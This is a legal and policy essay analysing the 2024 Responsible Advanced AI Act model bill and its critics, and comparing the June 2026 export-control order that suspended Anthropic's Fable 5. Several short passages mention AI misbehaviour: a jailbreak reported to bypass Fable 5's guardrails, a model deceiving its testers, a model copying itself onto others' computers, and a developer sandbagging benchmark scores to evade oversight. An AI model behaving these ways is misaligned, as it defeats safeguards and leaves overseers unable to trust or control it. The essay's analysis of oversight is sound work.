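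The word "material" would exclude a token change to a minor number, but the main threshold and the main fine are clearly material. A flat percentage is also a poor measure. Lowering a benchmark trigger by 20%, from 80% to 64%, could bring in a class of weaker models, while a 20% change in training FLOP is trivial when systems differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

Zvi agreed with Chilson on this point. He accepted the drafters' premise that two rules can look alike and differ in substance, particularly when the technology has changed in between. But he called it "clearly shenanigans" to change a penalty by 20% and claim the rule is substantially new, and he wanted the provision removed. He suggested instead that an agency flag any rule that might resemble a rejected one. Congress could then send it back as already rejected, or approve it if an election or a small revision had changed enough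 minds.

The clause would probably have worked as written, since Congress can change one of its own earlier laws for a particular agency. That makes it a more serious problem than a clause that courts would ignore.

### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its general authority over power-plant emissions to push the electricity industry from coal towards other sources. The agency needed clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine.

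The model act names the doctrine in the heading of one clause. In that clause, Congress would declare that it intends to let the agency reduce major security risks from advanced general-purpose AI "using any and all of the methods described in this Act". The clause would also authorise the agency to make policy judgements about safety measures and instruct courts to interpret the act broadly.

Chilson counted this clause among those he thought were meant to avoid checks from Congress and the courts. It is a strange example, because the clause would provide the explicit statement from Congress that the doctrine requires. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, and they advise legislators to grant the authority unambiguously. They think a law need not spell out each policy if the policies clearly fall within the agency's power. The permit sections would do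 more to establish that authority than the declaration of intent, since judges give more weight to a specific grant of power than to a general statement of intent.

Zvi was less comfortable with the clause. He thought the drafters had worded it to give the agency as much freedom as possible until Congress passed another law, and he hoped the wording would bother readers. But he doubted that Congress could keep up with AI by legislating each detail, so he did not ask for the clause to be removed.

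Less than three months after the act's release, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (June 2024) that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. This weakens the act's instruction to interpret it broadly, because the Administrator could no longer count on judges to accept a broad reading of a vague phrase. The ruling does much less harm to powers that Congress delegates expressly. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a pesticide law that defines "pest" to include any organism that the EPA's Administrator declares to be one. The act's authority to set and revise AI thresholds is also an express delegation, and *Loper Bright* left room for such delegations.

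Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it cannot remove that constitutional limit by declaring its intent. The limit is loose, however. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied it and upheld a telephone subsidy programme that left the size of the charges largely to the regulator. A future Court might be stricter, but reducing major security risks from AI is probably a clear enough purpose under the present test.

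### Stricter rules in court

A court can normally set aside an agency rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". A rule fails this test if the agency ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A court can also reject a rule if the agency skipped a required procedure.

The act would change this for any rule that made a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter. A court could weaken or set aside such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. That standard is higher than the balance of probabilities ordinarily used in civil cases, but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

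For example, if the agency lowered a benchmark trigger from 80% to 60% without explanation, and a company proved in court that the agency had ignored all the evidence against the change, the company would probably win under ordinary law. Under this clause, the company would also have to either persuade the judge that a badly reasoned rule exceeds the agency's authority or prove that restoring the old trigger would not be dangerous, which is close to impossible with a poorly understood technology.

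Zvi wrote that the clause "doesn't sound awesome". His instinct was that a judge would laugh at it, though Gemini predicted that courts would respect it. He eventually found the two exceptions reasonable, and assumed that a court would strike down a rule that went too far anyway. That assumption is generous, because the clause is meant to stop courts from doing so in many cases. The clause has less force against constitutional claims, since courts are very reluctant to read a law as barring them.

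Part of the clause fits poorly with *Loper Bright*. Whether an agency has exceeded its authority is mostly a question of law, which judges now decide independently, and a standard of proof is meant for disputed facts. The rest of the clause might survive, because *Loper Bright* rested on a statute about agency procedure and Congress can write a different rule for one agency. But the clause may not have been necessary. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on factual and technical judgements within their authority. An agency that properly explained a stricter AI threshold would already have a good chance in court, so the clause would mainly help one that did not.

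### The ratchet

Chilson, writing in Reason, criticised a one-way ratchet that would make the agency's rules hard to "weaken or loosen". Under ordinary law, an agency must give a reasoned explanation for either tightening or loosening a rule. The Supreme Court's leading case on arbitrary rules, from 1983, was about an agency that had scrapped a car safety requirement without adequate reasons.

Other US laws also contain ratchets. Congress has forbidden the Energy Department to weaken an efficiency standard for household appliances once it has set one, which is stricter than anything Chilson describes. The argument for such a rule is that the industry will keep lobbying long after the public has stopped paying attention. But AI, unlike refrigerators, is a technology whose dangers nobody can yet measure, and the act's drafters knew that their first thresholds were guesses.

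Zvi did not give a verdict on the ratchet itself, but his view that the yearly review of thresholds should be "symmetrical" suggests he would not have liked it. The ratchet also makes the standard-of-review clause worse, because it would be hard for a court to set aside a mistaken strict rule or for the next Administrator to relax it. Chilson had good reason to see this as an attempt to bind future administrations, although Congress could always pass a new law.

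### Fees and fines

Most federal agencies depend on annual funding from Congress, and fines generally go to the Treasury. According to Chilson in Reason, the new agency would be funded by the fees and fines it collects, which would give it a reason to impose them and weaken Congress's control of its budget.

Funding of this kind is probably constitutional. In May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. The Court required only that a law identify the money's source and purpose. The act would also make the agency report statistics to Congress every year, though a report gives Congress much less leverage than control over the agency's budget would.

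Chilson's point about incentives is better, especially for fines. Zvi did not judge the funding as a whole, but he thought that any application fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. The drafters gave no figure for the fees and exempted research, fast-track and open-source applicants. It is hard to see how the agency could fund itself with small fees, since it would have few paying applicants and could pay many of its staff 150% of the usual base salary. If 20 companies each applied for four permits a year and the agency needed $100 million, the average fee would have to be $1.25 million. Otherwise the agency would need a lot of fines, or money from Congress after all.

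### The severability clause

Most severability clauses are a sentence or two asking the courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. The Responsible Advanced AI Act's clause is three paragraphs long and begins with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". The rest of the act would remain in force unless that would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. If striking a provision would leave the act ineffective, the courts "should amend" it to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

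Mittelsteadt misread this as almost literally claiming that AI is too scary for the Constitution and that courts therefore cannot strike the law down. The drafters accepted that a court might find parts of the act unconstitutional, and they required any repair to stay within the Constitution.

Zvi disliked the clause at first and then decided it was "actually good law". He pointed out that the second paragraph is weaker than a standard clause, since it would let a court strike down more of the act if the remainder would do harm. He defended the third with the 2012 case on President Obama's health care law, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy insurance because it could count as a tax. Zvi thought that if the justices had decided it was not a tax, they should have been able to turn it into one, as long as Congress had given them permission beforehand. He added that he might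 be misunderstanding something.

Federal courts can cut words out of a law, and they can read it narrowly if the words allow it, but they can't write new provisions, because the Constitution gives that job to Congress. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), a case about indecent material on the internet, the Supreme Court used a severability clause to remove two words from a statute and refused to rewrite the rest to save it. A judge would probably treat the third paragraph of the Responsible Advanced AI Act's severability clause as encouragement to read the act narrowly, and ignore the invitation to amend it. The second paragraph has a milder version of the same problem, since the judge would have to predict whether a partial AI safety law would be more dangerous than none.

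Congress can specify in a law what will replace a provision if the courts strike it down. A 1985 law on the federal deficit contained a fallback procedure in case the courts struck down the main one, and when the Supreme Court did so the following year, the fallback took effect. The model act could similarly have provided that if a court struck down the deployment permit, developers of high-concern systems would instead have to register them and test them every month.

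## Emergency powers

The permit rules are written for cases where the agency has weeks to read an application. Section 16 of the 2024 model act covers more urgent dangers and would let the government stop work that already had a permit. Chilson, in Reason, called these powers "dictatorial". Green-Lowe called them "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies".

### Who could act, and for how long

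The Administrator, acting alone, could halt frontier AI work for a limited period, though Chilson and Green-Lowe disagree about how long. The President could declare an emergency for up to a year because of an AI-related risk to national security. A longer emergency would need Congress's approval.

According to Zvi, a declaration would allow the government to:

- put existing permits on hold;
- order a halt to particular frontier AI work;
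- make developers adopt safety measures;
- take possession of a model's weights;
- restrict who can use AI hardware;
- impose a moratorium on the whole field;
- "take any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator thinks necessary against an imminent major security risk.

Zvi describes these as the President's powers. But the last item depends on the Administrator's judgement, and Chilson also says the Administrator would give the orders once the President has declared an emergency. It seems that the President would declare the emergency and the Administrator would then exercise the powers.

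The last item is broad, but the risk must be imminent and the action must fit the purpose of the act, so an Administrator could not use it to close a newspaper. In Zvi's summary, the other items need only the President's declaration, and he mentions no requirement that the risk behind a declaration be imminent. If that is right, the government could stop the whole industry on looser grounds than it would need for a small measure the drafters had not thought of.

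The act's rulemaking section adds that none of its procedures limit the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but section 11 of the April text covers permit appeals. The drafters probably renumbered the sections and missed this reference, and a court would probably disregard the mistake.

### Two months or six

Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe replied that Chilson had inflated the figure and that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

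Neither man quoted the clause, and Zvi's summary covers only the President's declaration, so their exchange does not settle which figure is correct. Green-Lowe's is more likely to be, because his organisation wrote the act and he was correcting a critic who had quoted from it and could easily have noticed an error. Both may also have been describing the same provision. If the Administrator's order could run for six months but needed the President's approval after two, Chilson would have taken his figure from the act and left out the condition, though this is a guess. The number may instead have changed between drafts, since the Center for AI Policy had posted an earlier version in March.

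| Time | On Green-Lowe's account | On Chilson's account |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The Administrator halts frontier AI work alone | The same |
| End of month 2 | The halt lapses unless the President approves it | The halt continues |
| End of month 6 | Any halt still in force has the President's approval | The Administrator's own authority runs out |
| From a presidential declaration | Up to 12 months of full emergency powers | The same |
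| After that | Congress must agree to an extension | The same |

If the President declared an emergency that began the day the Administrator's order expired, AI work could stop for 14 months by Green-Lowe's figure, or 18 months by Chilson's, before Congress had to approve anything. The difference matters mainly because it changes how long an unelected official could act alone.

Two months is still a long time. A laboratory would have to keep paying for its staff and data centres, and a small firm that sold a service built on another company's model might not survive. Neither writer mentions a rule against issuing a second order when the first lapses, and without one the limit would be easy to evade. The President's approval is also only a modest check, because the President chose the official who issues the order.

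Chilson's closing complaint about "unchecked emergency powers" is nonetheless wrong, even on his own figures. The Administrator's order would expire unless the President continued it, and a declared emergency could not continue past a year without Congress. The default expiry also helps because the President would have to take responsibility for continuing the order, whereas an order with no end date can survive because nobody gets round to cancelling it.

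### Guards, seizures and federal officers

Chilson wrote that once the President had declared an emergency, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software. He quoted provisions for guards "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" and "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment". The Administrator could also conscript the FBI and federal marshals and direct other federal law officers. Anyone who ignored an emergency order could go to prison.

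An order to close a data centre is useless if nobody can enforce it, so the guards are not very remarkable. The authority over the FBI is stranger, because the FBI and the marshals belong to the Justice Department and answer to the Attorney General. As Chilson describes it, the head of a technical agency, presumably chosen for knowing about AI, could give orders to another department's armed officers.

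Destroying a model would be the most serious emergency power. Chilson did not quote the act on this and Zvi does not list it, though the clause on other actions might cover it. A company can restart a suspended model within days, but it has to train the model again if officials delete every copy of the weights. Some emergencies would call for deletion, such as a model copying itself onto other people's computers, but for most dangers keeping a sealed copy would be enough. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Center for AI Policy later advertised provisions for compensating innocent parties in the act's 2025 version.

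In the same paragraph, Chilson listed subpoenas, compelled testimony, raids and "proactive" investigations. He did not say these required an emergency, and they seem to be among the agency's ordinary enforcement powers.

### Whether a President would act anyway

Zvi defended section 16 although he disliked it and was less confident about it than about most of the act. He accepted that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency will create one in order to do so. But he wanted critics to explain what a President should do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to the country, and he did not consider waiting for Congress to pass a law a serious answer. He thought the President already had the power in practice to shut such a system down, and hated it more when a government did this and called it something else. A commenter on his post said the government might simply fire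 missiles into Google's data centres and argue about the legality afterwards.

If Zvi is right about how Presidents behave, the government will improvise an emergency power even if the law doesn't grant one. An improvised power has no expiry date and no official legally responsible for it.

President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War, supports both sides. He acted without statutory authority, as Zvi would expect, but the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, largely because Congress had not given him the power. Section 16 would have provided that authority. A critic of the act can therefore reply that not having such a statute is a safeguard, at least when the emergency lasts long enough for a court to hear the case.

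Another weakness in the argument for written limits is that a new statute restrains a President only if it replaces the older powers he could use instead. Zvi mentions nothing in section 16 that would have made that section the government's only way to stop an AI project.

### Existing emergency law

Zvi said he was confused about which emergency powers already exist. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) addressed much the same question in the same month as Green-Lowe's letter. They thought a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, but found that several existing laws could do part of the job. Among the most promising were the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

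Under the Defense Production Act, the President can make companies accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that a President could use these powers to monopolise what developers need for frontier training, effectively banning private training runs. Congress did not write the law for this purpose, and a company would certainly sue.

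The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions in response to a foreign threat, after declaring a national emergency. Such an emergency expires after a year, but the President can renew it without a vote in Congress. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it. The 2024 model act is stricter on this point, because it would require Congress to agree to a second year.

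| Power | Who acts | Emergency declaration | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model act, first stage | The Administrator | Not needed | Two months without the President, according to Green-Lowe |
| 2024 model act, second stage | The President, then the Administrator | Needed | One year, then Congress |
| IEEPA | The President | Needed | One year, renewable by the President |
| Defense Production Act | The President | Generally not needed | No fixed limit on an order |
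| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Not needed | No fixed limit on an order |

Seizure also has precedents. Under Title 42 of the United States Code, the Administrator of the federal disaster agency can acquire materials and facilities for emergency preparedness by compulsory purchase and take possession of them immediately. The second stage of the model act follows the pattern of an older civil defence law in the Code, which gave its own Administrator emergency powers that took effect only once an emergency had been proclaimed.

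The first stage, in which the Administrator acts alone, looks more like aviation law. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration can issue emergency safety orders without asking the President. In 1979 the agency's head used this kind of authority to ground every American DC-10 for about five weeks after a crash in Chicago. That grounding is not usually called dictatorial, but it covered one type of aircraft after a known accident, and airlines could keep flying their other planes. The model act's Administrator could stop a whole industry because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

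### The Fable 5 order of June 2026

Two years after the argument in Reason, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra guardrails to contain Mythos's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, the company received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees.

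The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Presumably it could not sort its customers by nationality that evening. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

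The letter gave no details of the security concern. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's guardrails and supposedly gave it the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

The department partly eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones. They called the directive the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

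The legal basis was doubtful. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country, and the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. But users of a hosted model receive its answers, not its weights, so it is debatable whether they receive an export at all. Anthropic would also have struggled to get a quick ruling, because the 2018 export control law exempts most of these decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court.

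Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objected that officials had been caught by surprise and had used "potentially legally questionable" powers, with no due process for the company. He took no position on whether the order was wise, but he called the result a de facto licensing regime and wanted Congress to replace it with a proper law. His 2024 memo, however, had listed export controls among the promising tools for overseeing AI.

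Other commentators worried about what would follow. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that more security controls on AI development might follow. The White House had already asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the American advocacy group ARI, complained that the administration was regularly holding back models on "unspecified criteria".

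In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted officials to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The law firm Haug Partners doubted that, without new legislation, the President could compel developers to give the government early access to their models. The administration's early-access programme, created by executive order, was voluntary.

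### Fable 5 under the 2024 model act

In June 2026 the administration acted without a dedicated statute, as Zvi had predicted a President would, and over much less than the imminent catastrophe he had in mind. This also supports Chilson's argument, because an official who would pull a model over a disputed jailbreak might use section 16 just as readily, and "AI-related national security risk" is broad enough to cover the case. However, section 16 could have stopped every frontier developer, while the letter to Anthropic concerned only two of its models.

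The episode doesn't show how the harsher powers would work, because nobody seized weights, sent guards or declared a moratorium, and Anthropic complied the same day and then negotiated.

The Fable 5 case allows a rough test of the time limits. The model was back after eighteen days, well within two months, so neither Green-Lowe's limit nor Chilson's would have brought it back sooner. Anthropic needed to see the evidence against its model and have someone independent hear its answer. The act would let a company appeal if it was refused a permit, but Zvi, Chilson and Green-Lowe do not describe a similar appeal for a company that received an emergency order.

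Under the act, Fable 5 would almost certainly have been a high-concern system, and Anthropic would have needed a deployment permit before releasing it. The agency's evaluators might have found the jailbreak at that stage, or they might have missed it. Anthropic's own testers apparently either missed it or thought it unimportant. If the jailbreak had come to light after release, the Administrator could have stopped the model under section 16. But the Commerce Department could also have sent the same letter, unless Congress had added a clause making section 16 the only way to halt an AI system on safety grounds.

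## Civil liability, criminal penalties and the chip registry

The permit rules need a way to catch and deter people who ignore them. Section 12 of the 2024 model act would track high-performance AI chips, section 14 would let victims sue developers, and section 15 would make some violations crimes. Chilson, in Reason, attacked the chip registry and the criminal penalties. He did not mention civil liability, although it might have cost AI companies more than anything else in the act. This may be because libertarians often prefer lawsuits after an accident to permits beforehand.

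### Who could sue

According to Zvi, section 14 gives AI developers a duty of care, which means they must take reasonable precautions and can be sued for negligence if they don't. It also imposes strict liability, but he does not say which harms fall under which rule. CAIP's 2023 proposal kept strict liability for extreme harms.

The act includes private and public rights of action, so both victims and the government could sue. The private right matters because courts seldom let people sue over a breach of federal law unless Congress has clearly allowed it. A court could also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant.

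The Act would prevent developers from escaping liability by arguing that a model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. Negligence normally depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, but AI systems often surprise the people who build them. Developers could therefore often argue that the harm was unforeseeable, leaving victims to bear the losses. The Act would place those losses on the company that chose to build the system.

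The open-source rule is harsher because a developer who gives a model away earns nothing from it and cannot recall it. But victims would still have to prove causation. If a stranger retrained a free model to commit a crime, a court might decide that the stranger, not the developer, had caused the harm.

Zvi also mentions an exception for "bona fide error" but does not give its wording. US debt-collection law uses the same phrase, and there a collector is not liable for an unintentional violation if it had reasonable procedures to prevent that kind of mistake. If the drafters borrowed this rule, a developer might escape liability when an employee uploaded the wrong version of a model despite sensible checks, but would still be liable if its model deceived testers in a way nobody predicted. The exception could make section 14 much milder than "strict" suggests, though the developer would have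 to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

### A developer, a deployer and a poisoned water supply

Suppose a large developer licenses a high-concern model to a small firm that sells control software to water companies. The model does something nobody expected and overdoses a town's water with a treatment chemical, causing $100 million of harm. The small firm had skipped a test that the developer recommended. A jury decides that the developer is 70% responsible and the firm 30%, but the firm has only $5 million in assets and insurance.

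The residents could sue the developer under section 14 without proving it was careless. Zvi's summary mentions only developers, so they would probably have to sue the small firm under ordinary state law, relying on the skipped test. If both are liable, how much each owes depends on whether liability is joint and several. If it is, each defendant owes the victims the whole amount, but the victims can collect it only once.

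| | Each defendant owes only its share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finally pays | $70 million | $95 million |
| Small firm finally pays | $5 million | $5 million |
| Residents never recover | $25 million | Nothing |

Under the act's rule, the residents could collect the full $100 million from the developer. The developer could then normally claim $30 million from the small firm, but would get only $5 million. The rule moves the risk of a bankrupt defendant from the victims to whichever defendant has money, which will not always be the developer. If a university laboratory had built the model and a big utility had deployed it, the utility could end up paying most of the laboratory's share, provided the utility was liable at all.

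Punitive damages could greatly increase the total owed. The Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss, which would still allow $900 million in this example.

The threat of damages is a weaker deterrent for much bigger disasters. A company with $50 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of harm, so the remaining $4.95 trillion gives it no extra reason to be careful. The agency could make insurance a condition of a permit, which Zvi welcomed, but no insurer would cover an unlimited catastrophe. Liability therefore works best for serious accidents that leave the developer solvent, and those were not CAIP's main worry.

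### Whether the terms were extreme

Zvi supports strict liability in principle but thought the act set its terms "maximally high, at least within the range of sanity". He admitted he was no legal expert, guessed that the section went too far, and recommended a compromise.

Other proposals suggest he was roughly right. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, went further in one respect, proposing that AI firms be collectively liable for catastrophic damages so that they would have a reason to monitor one another. Under the 2024 model act, a developer would not have to pay for a disaster that only its rival had caused.

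The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill that also imposes strict, joint and several liability and rules out the defence that a model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". But its strict liability covers only catastrophic harm. In a short case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies. In the water example, such a contract might leave the $5 million firm liable for all the harm. A companion bill, the institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and would allow joint and several liability across the chain of companies that supply and use them.

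Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred to develop the existing law of negligence. He wanted courts to widen the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior is much like that of a person committing a serious wrong. He also wanted to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a victim use the failure itself as evidence when the precise defect is hard to prove. This would address part of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about evidence while keeping liability based on fault.

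Ball (2025) proposed the opposite approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under his plan, developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government oversees, and in return would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models.

Zvi excused the act's severity as "the way of model bills". An outside group can ask for everything it wants and leave the bargaining to legislators, and the Center for AI Policy did invite congressional offices to use only part of the text. However, Green-Lowe urged Congress to pass the act "swiftly" and gave no sign that its liability terms were a starting point for negotiation. The custom explains the severe terms but doesn't make them good law, and a legislator who copied section 14 would copy all of them. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill is also a model bill,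 yet it includes a limit.

### Felonies and misdemeanours

The table gives the main offences in section 15, as Zvi reports them.

| Conduct | Grade | State of mind, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order and not taking the steps in one's power to comply | Felony | Not specified |
| Training a system after the agency has refused a permit | Felony | Not specified |
| Breaking the conditions of a permit | Felony | Knowing |
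| Making false statements in an application | Felony | Knowing |
| Claiming an intention to take safety precautions | Felony | Fraudulent |
| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | Misdemeanour | Not specified |
| Failing to meet requirements | Misdemeanour | Reckless |
| Submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Misdemeanour | Knowing |
| Sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny | Misdemeanour | Intentional |

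Zvi gives the penalties as 10 to 25 years for a felony, and six months to a year plus fines for a misdemeanour. These figures probably describe the maximum possible sentence, so a convicted felon would not necessarily spend at least ten years in prison. Federal sentencing law defines a Class C felony as one with a maximum sentence of at least 10 but less than 25 years, and a Class A misdemeanour as one with a maximum of more than six months and up to a year. The figures match these definitions so closely that the act probably named these two classes. Where a law names Class C and gives no other figure, the maximum is 12 years, and the judge can impose far less.

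That is still severe, though other federal laws are comparable. Deliberately breaking US export controls carries up to 20 years.

Zvi wondered whether the felony penalties were too harsh but guessed that they were fine, because the government would have to prove that a defendant knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. He agreed that an engineer who disregarded a permit condition would often not deserve a decade in prison, and hoped prosecutors would look to more senior people at the company. Robins thought the punishments were too light for some violations that could prove pivotal.

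Zvi noticed that a company that trains a dangerous model after being refused a permit commits a felony, while one that trains the same model without ever applying apparently commits only a misdemeanour. A company that expected a refusal would therefore be safer not applying, and the agency would lose its chance to examine the plan.

The distinction has some logic, because a refusal proves that a company knew it lacked permission, while a company that never applied may have misunderstood the rules. But the drafters could have made knowledge the test in both cases. Zvi saw no reason to be lenient with people who knowingly improve a frontier model without a permit, although he thought merely using such a model was different.

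He also wanted benchmark sabotage to be a felony. A developer whose model would score 83% on a listed benchmark in a monthly test could make it fail enough questions to score 78%. The system would then stay in the medium tier, and the developer would continue training without applying for a permit. This does at least as much damage as lying on an application. Existing federal law partly covers this, since knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

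### The chip registry

The agency can enforce permits only if it can find whoever is training large models. Advanced chips are harder to hide than software, and only a few companies make them, so a register of their owners could show who has enough to train such models. Chilson wrote that it would be a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered microchip without the required form.

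A single chip is not dangerous by the act's own measure. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when CAIP released the act, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, it performs roughly 1.3×10^22 FLOP a year, so one chip would take about 80 years to reach the medium tier's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and 80 chips would take about a year. The best argument for counting chips individually is that if small purchases were exempt, a buyer could assemble a cluster a few chips at a time.

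The charge depends heavily on which chips are covered. Zvi asked "Can we say what counts here?" and gave no figure. CAIP's later draft defines "high-performance AI chip" by technical thresholds that the Administrator can change, and Gemini told Zvi that the 2024 act also let the Administrator update technical definitions. US export rules from October 2023 restricted sales to China of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about $1,600. If the registry had used the same threshold, a student selling a second-hand gaming computer might have needed the form, whereas a registry limited to data-centre chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, would have affected hardly any private individuals.

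Chilson also left out the seller's state of mind, and Zvi's account doesn't include it either. When a criminal law doesn't specify a state of mind, US courts usually require some guilty knowledge. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that a man could not be convicted of having an unregistered machine gun unless he knew his rifle could fire automatically. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), which concerned hand grenades, the government did not have to prove that the owner knew they were unregistered. A computer chip is more innocent to own than a machine gun or a grenade, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the student knew what kind of chip was in the computer, but might not have to show that the student knew about the form.

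Chilson may well be right that one chip was enough, but he did not show that "you will have committed a crime." A civil fine for small transfers would have served the registry's purpose with less risk to people who had only missed some paperwork.

A now-defunct Senate bill of December 2024, published by GovInfo, instead defined a "covered data center" by its total computing capacity. That would spare owners of single chips but miss a developer who spread the work across many small sites. Robins saw the same problem in the model act, citing a Google paper on training without a large stock of specialised hardware in one place. Zvi shared the concern but expected such training to be too inefficient for dangerous models for some time.

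### Subpoenas, raids and "proactive" investigations

In Reason, Chilson also objected that the Administrator could summon witnesses, raid premises and demand any evidence that seemed relevant, even in a "proactive" and speculative investigation. Most of these powers are ordinary. The Federal Trade Commission, where Chilson was chief technologist, can issue subpoenas and compel testimony. In a 1950 case about the commission, the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to assure itself that it is not. Witnesses would keep their constitutional right against self-incrimination, which companies do not have.

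Raids are more serious because the Constitution generally requires officials to get a judge's warrant before searching business premises without consent, and an ordinary statute can't remove that requirement. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling guns, and the government might argue that frontier AI is one of them. Chilson did not say whether the act required a warrant. He also mentioned "prosecutorial" powers, which would be unusual if he meant criminal cases, because federal agencies normally refer those to the Justice Department.

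CAIP is not known to have replied on any of these points. Green-Lowe's letter does not mention the registry, the investigations, the prison terms or the liability of staff. The letter was only a few paragraphs long, so these omissions are not an admission, but they leave Chilson's account of the clauses uncontested. When CAIP released the act, it openly listed hardware monitoring and "civil and criminal liability measures" among the key provisions.

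### Officials who refuse their duties

The agency's employees could also face prosecution for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform duties under the act. Chilson quoted those words but did not discuss the clause's purpose, which was probably to stop a President who disliked the law from appointing people who would not enforce it.

The idea has a precedent in tax law, which makes it a crime for a revenue officer to neglect official duties with intent to defeat the tax code. Neither an honest mistake nor slow work would meet the wording Chilson quotes. But many of the agency's duties would involve judgement, such as deciding how many points an applicant's safety plan deserved, and a cautious employee might refuse a borderline permit to avoid being accused of shirking.

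The clause would also be weakest in the situation it seems designed for, when an administration tells the agency's staff to stop enforcing the act. The Justice Department, which brings federal prosecutions, answers to the President, so it would be unlikely to charge staff for obeying. Their main risk would be prosecution under the next administration.

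## The bill as evidence of what the AI safety movement wants

Chilson's article in Reason, subtitled "Proposed bills reveal the extreme measures E.A.'s AI doomsayers support", listed the act's powers. He wanted readers to judge the whole AI safety movement by the draft. He also wanted them to judge SB 1047 by the draft, although that bill came from different people and had a real chance of becoming law.

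### Chilson's argument

His reasoning has four steps:

1. People with extreme views on AI publish manifestos but rarely write legislation, so a complete bill is unusually good evidence of how far they would go.
2. The 2024 model act is such a bill, and it is authoritarian.
3. The groups behind the act and SB 1047 have the same sort of funders and ideas.
4. People should therefore read SB 1047's milder language in the light of the act.

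A bill is more specific evidence of what a movement wants than a manifesto. Anyone can call for safe AI, but someone writing a statute has to decide who can refuse a permit and what happens to people who go ahead anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly welcomed the full text because it let people argue about specific proposals and how strict they should be.

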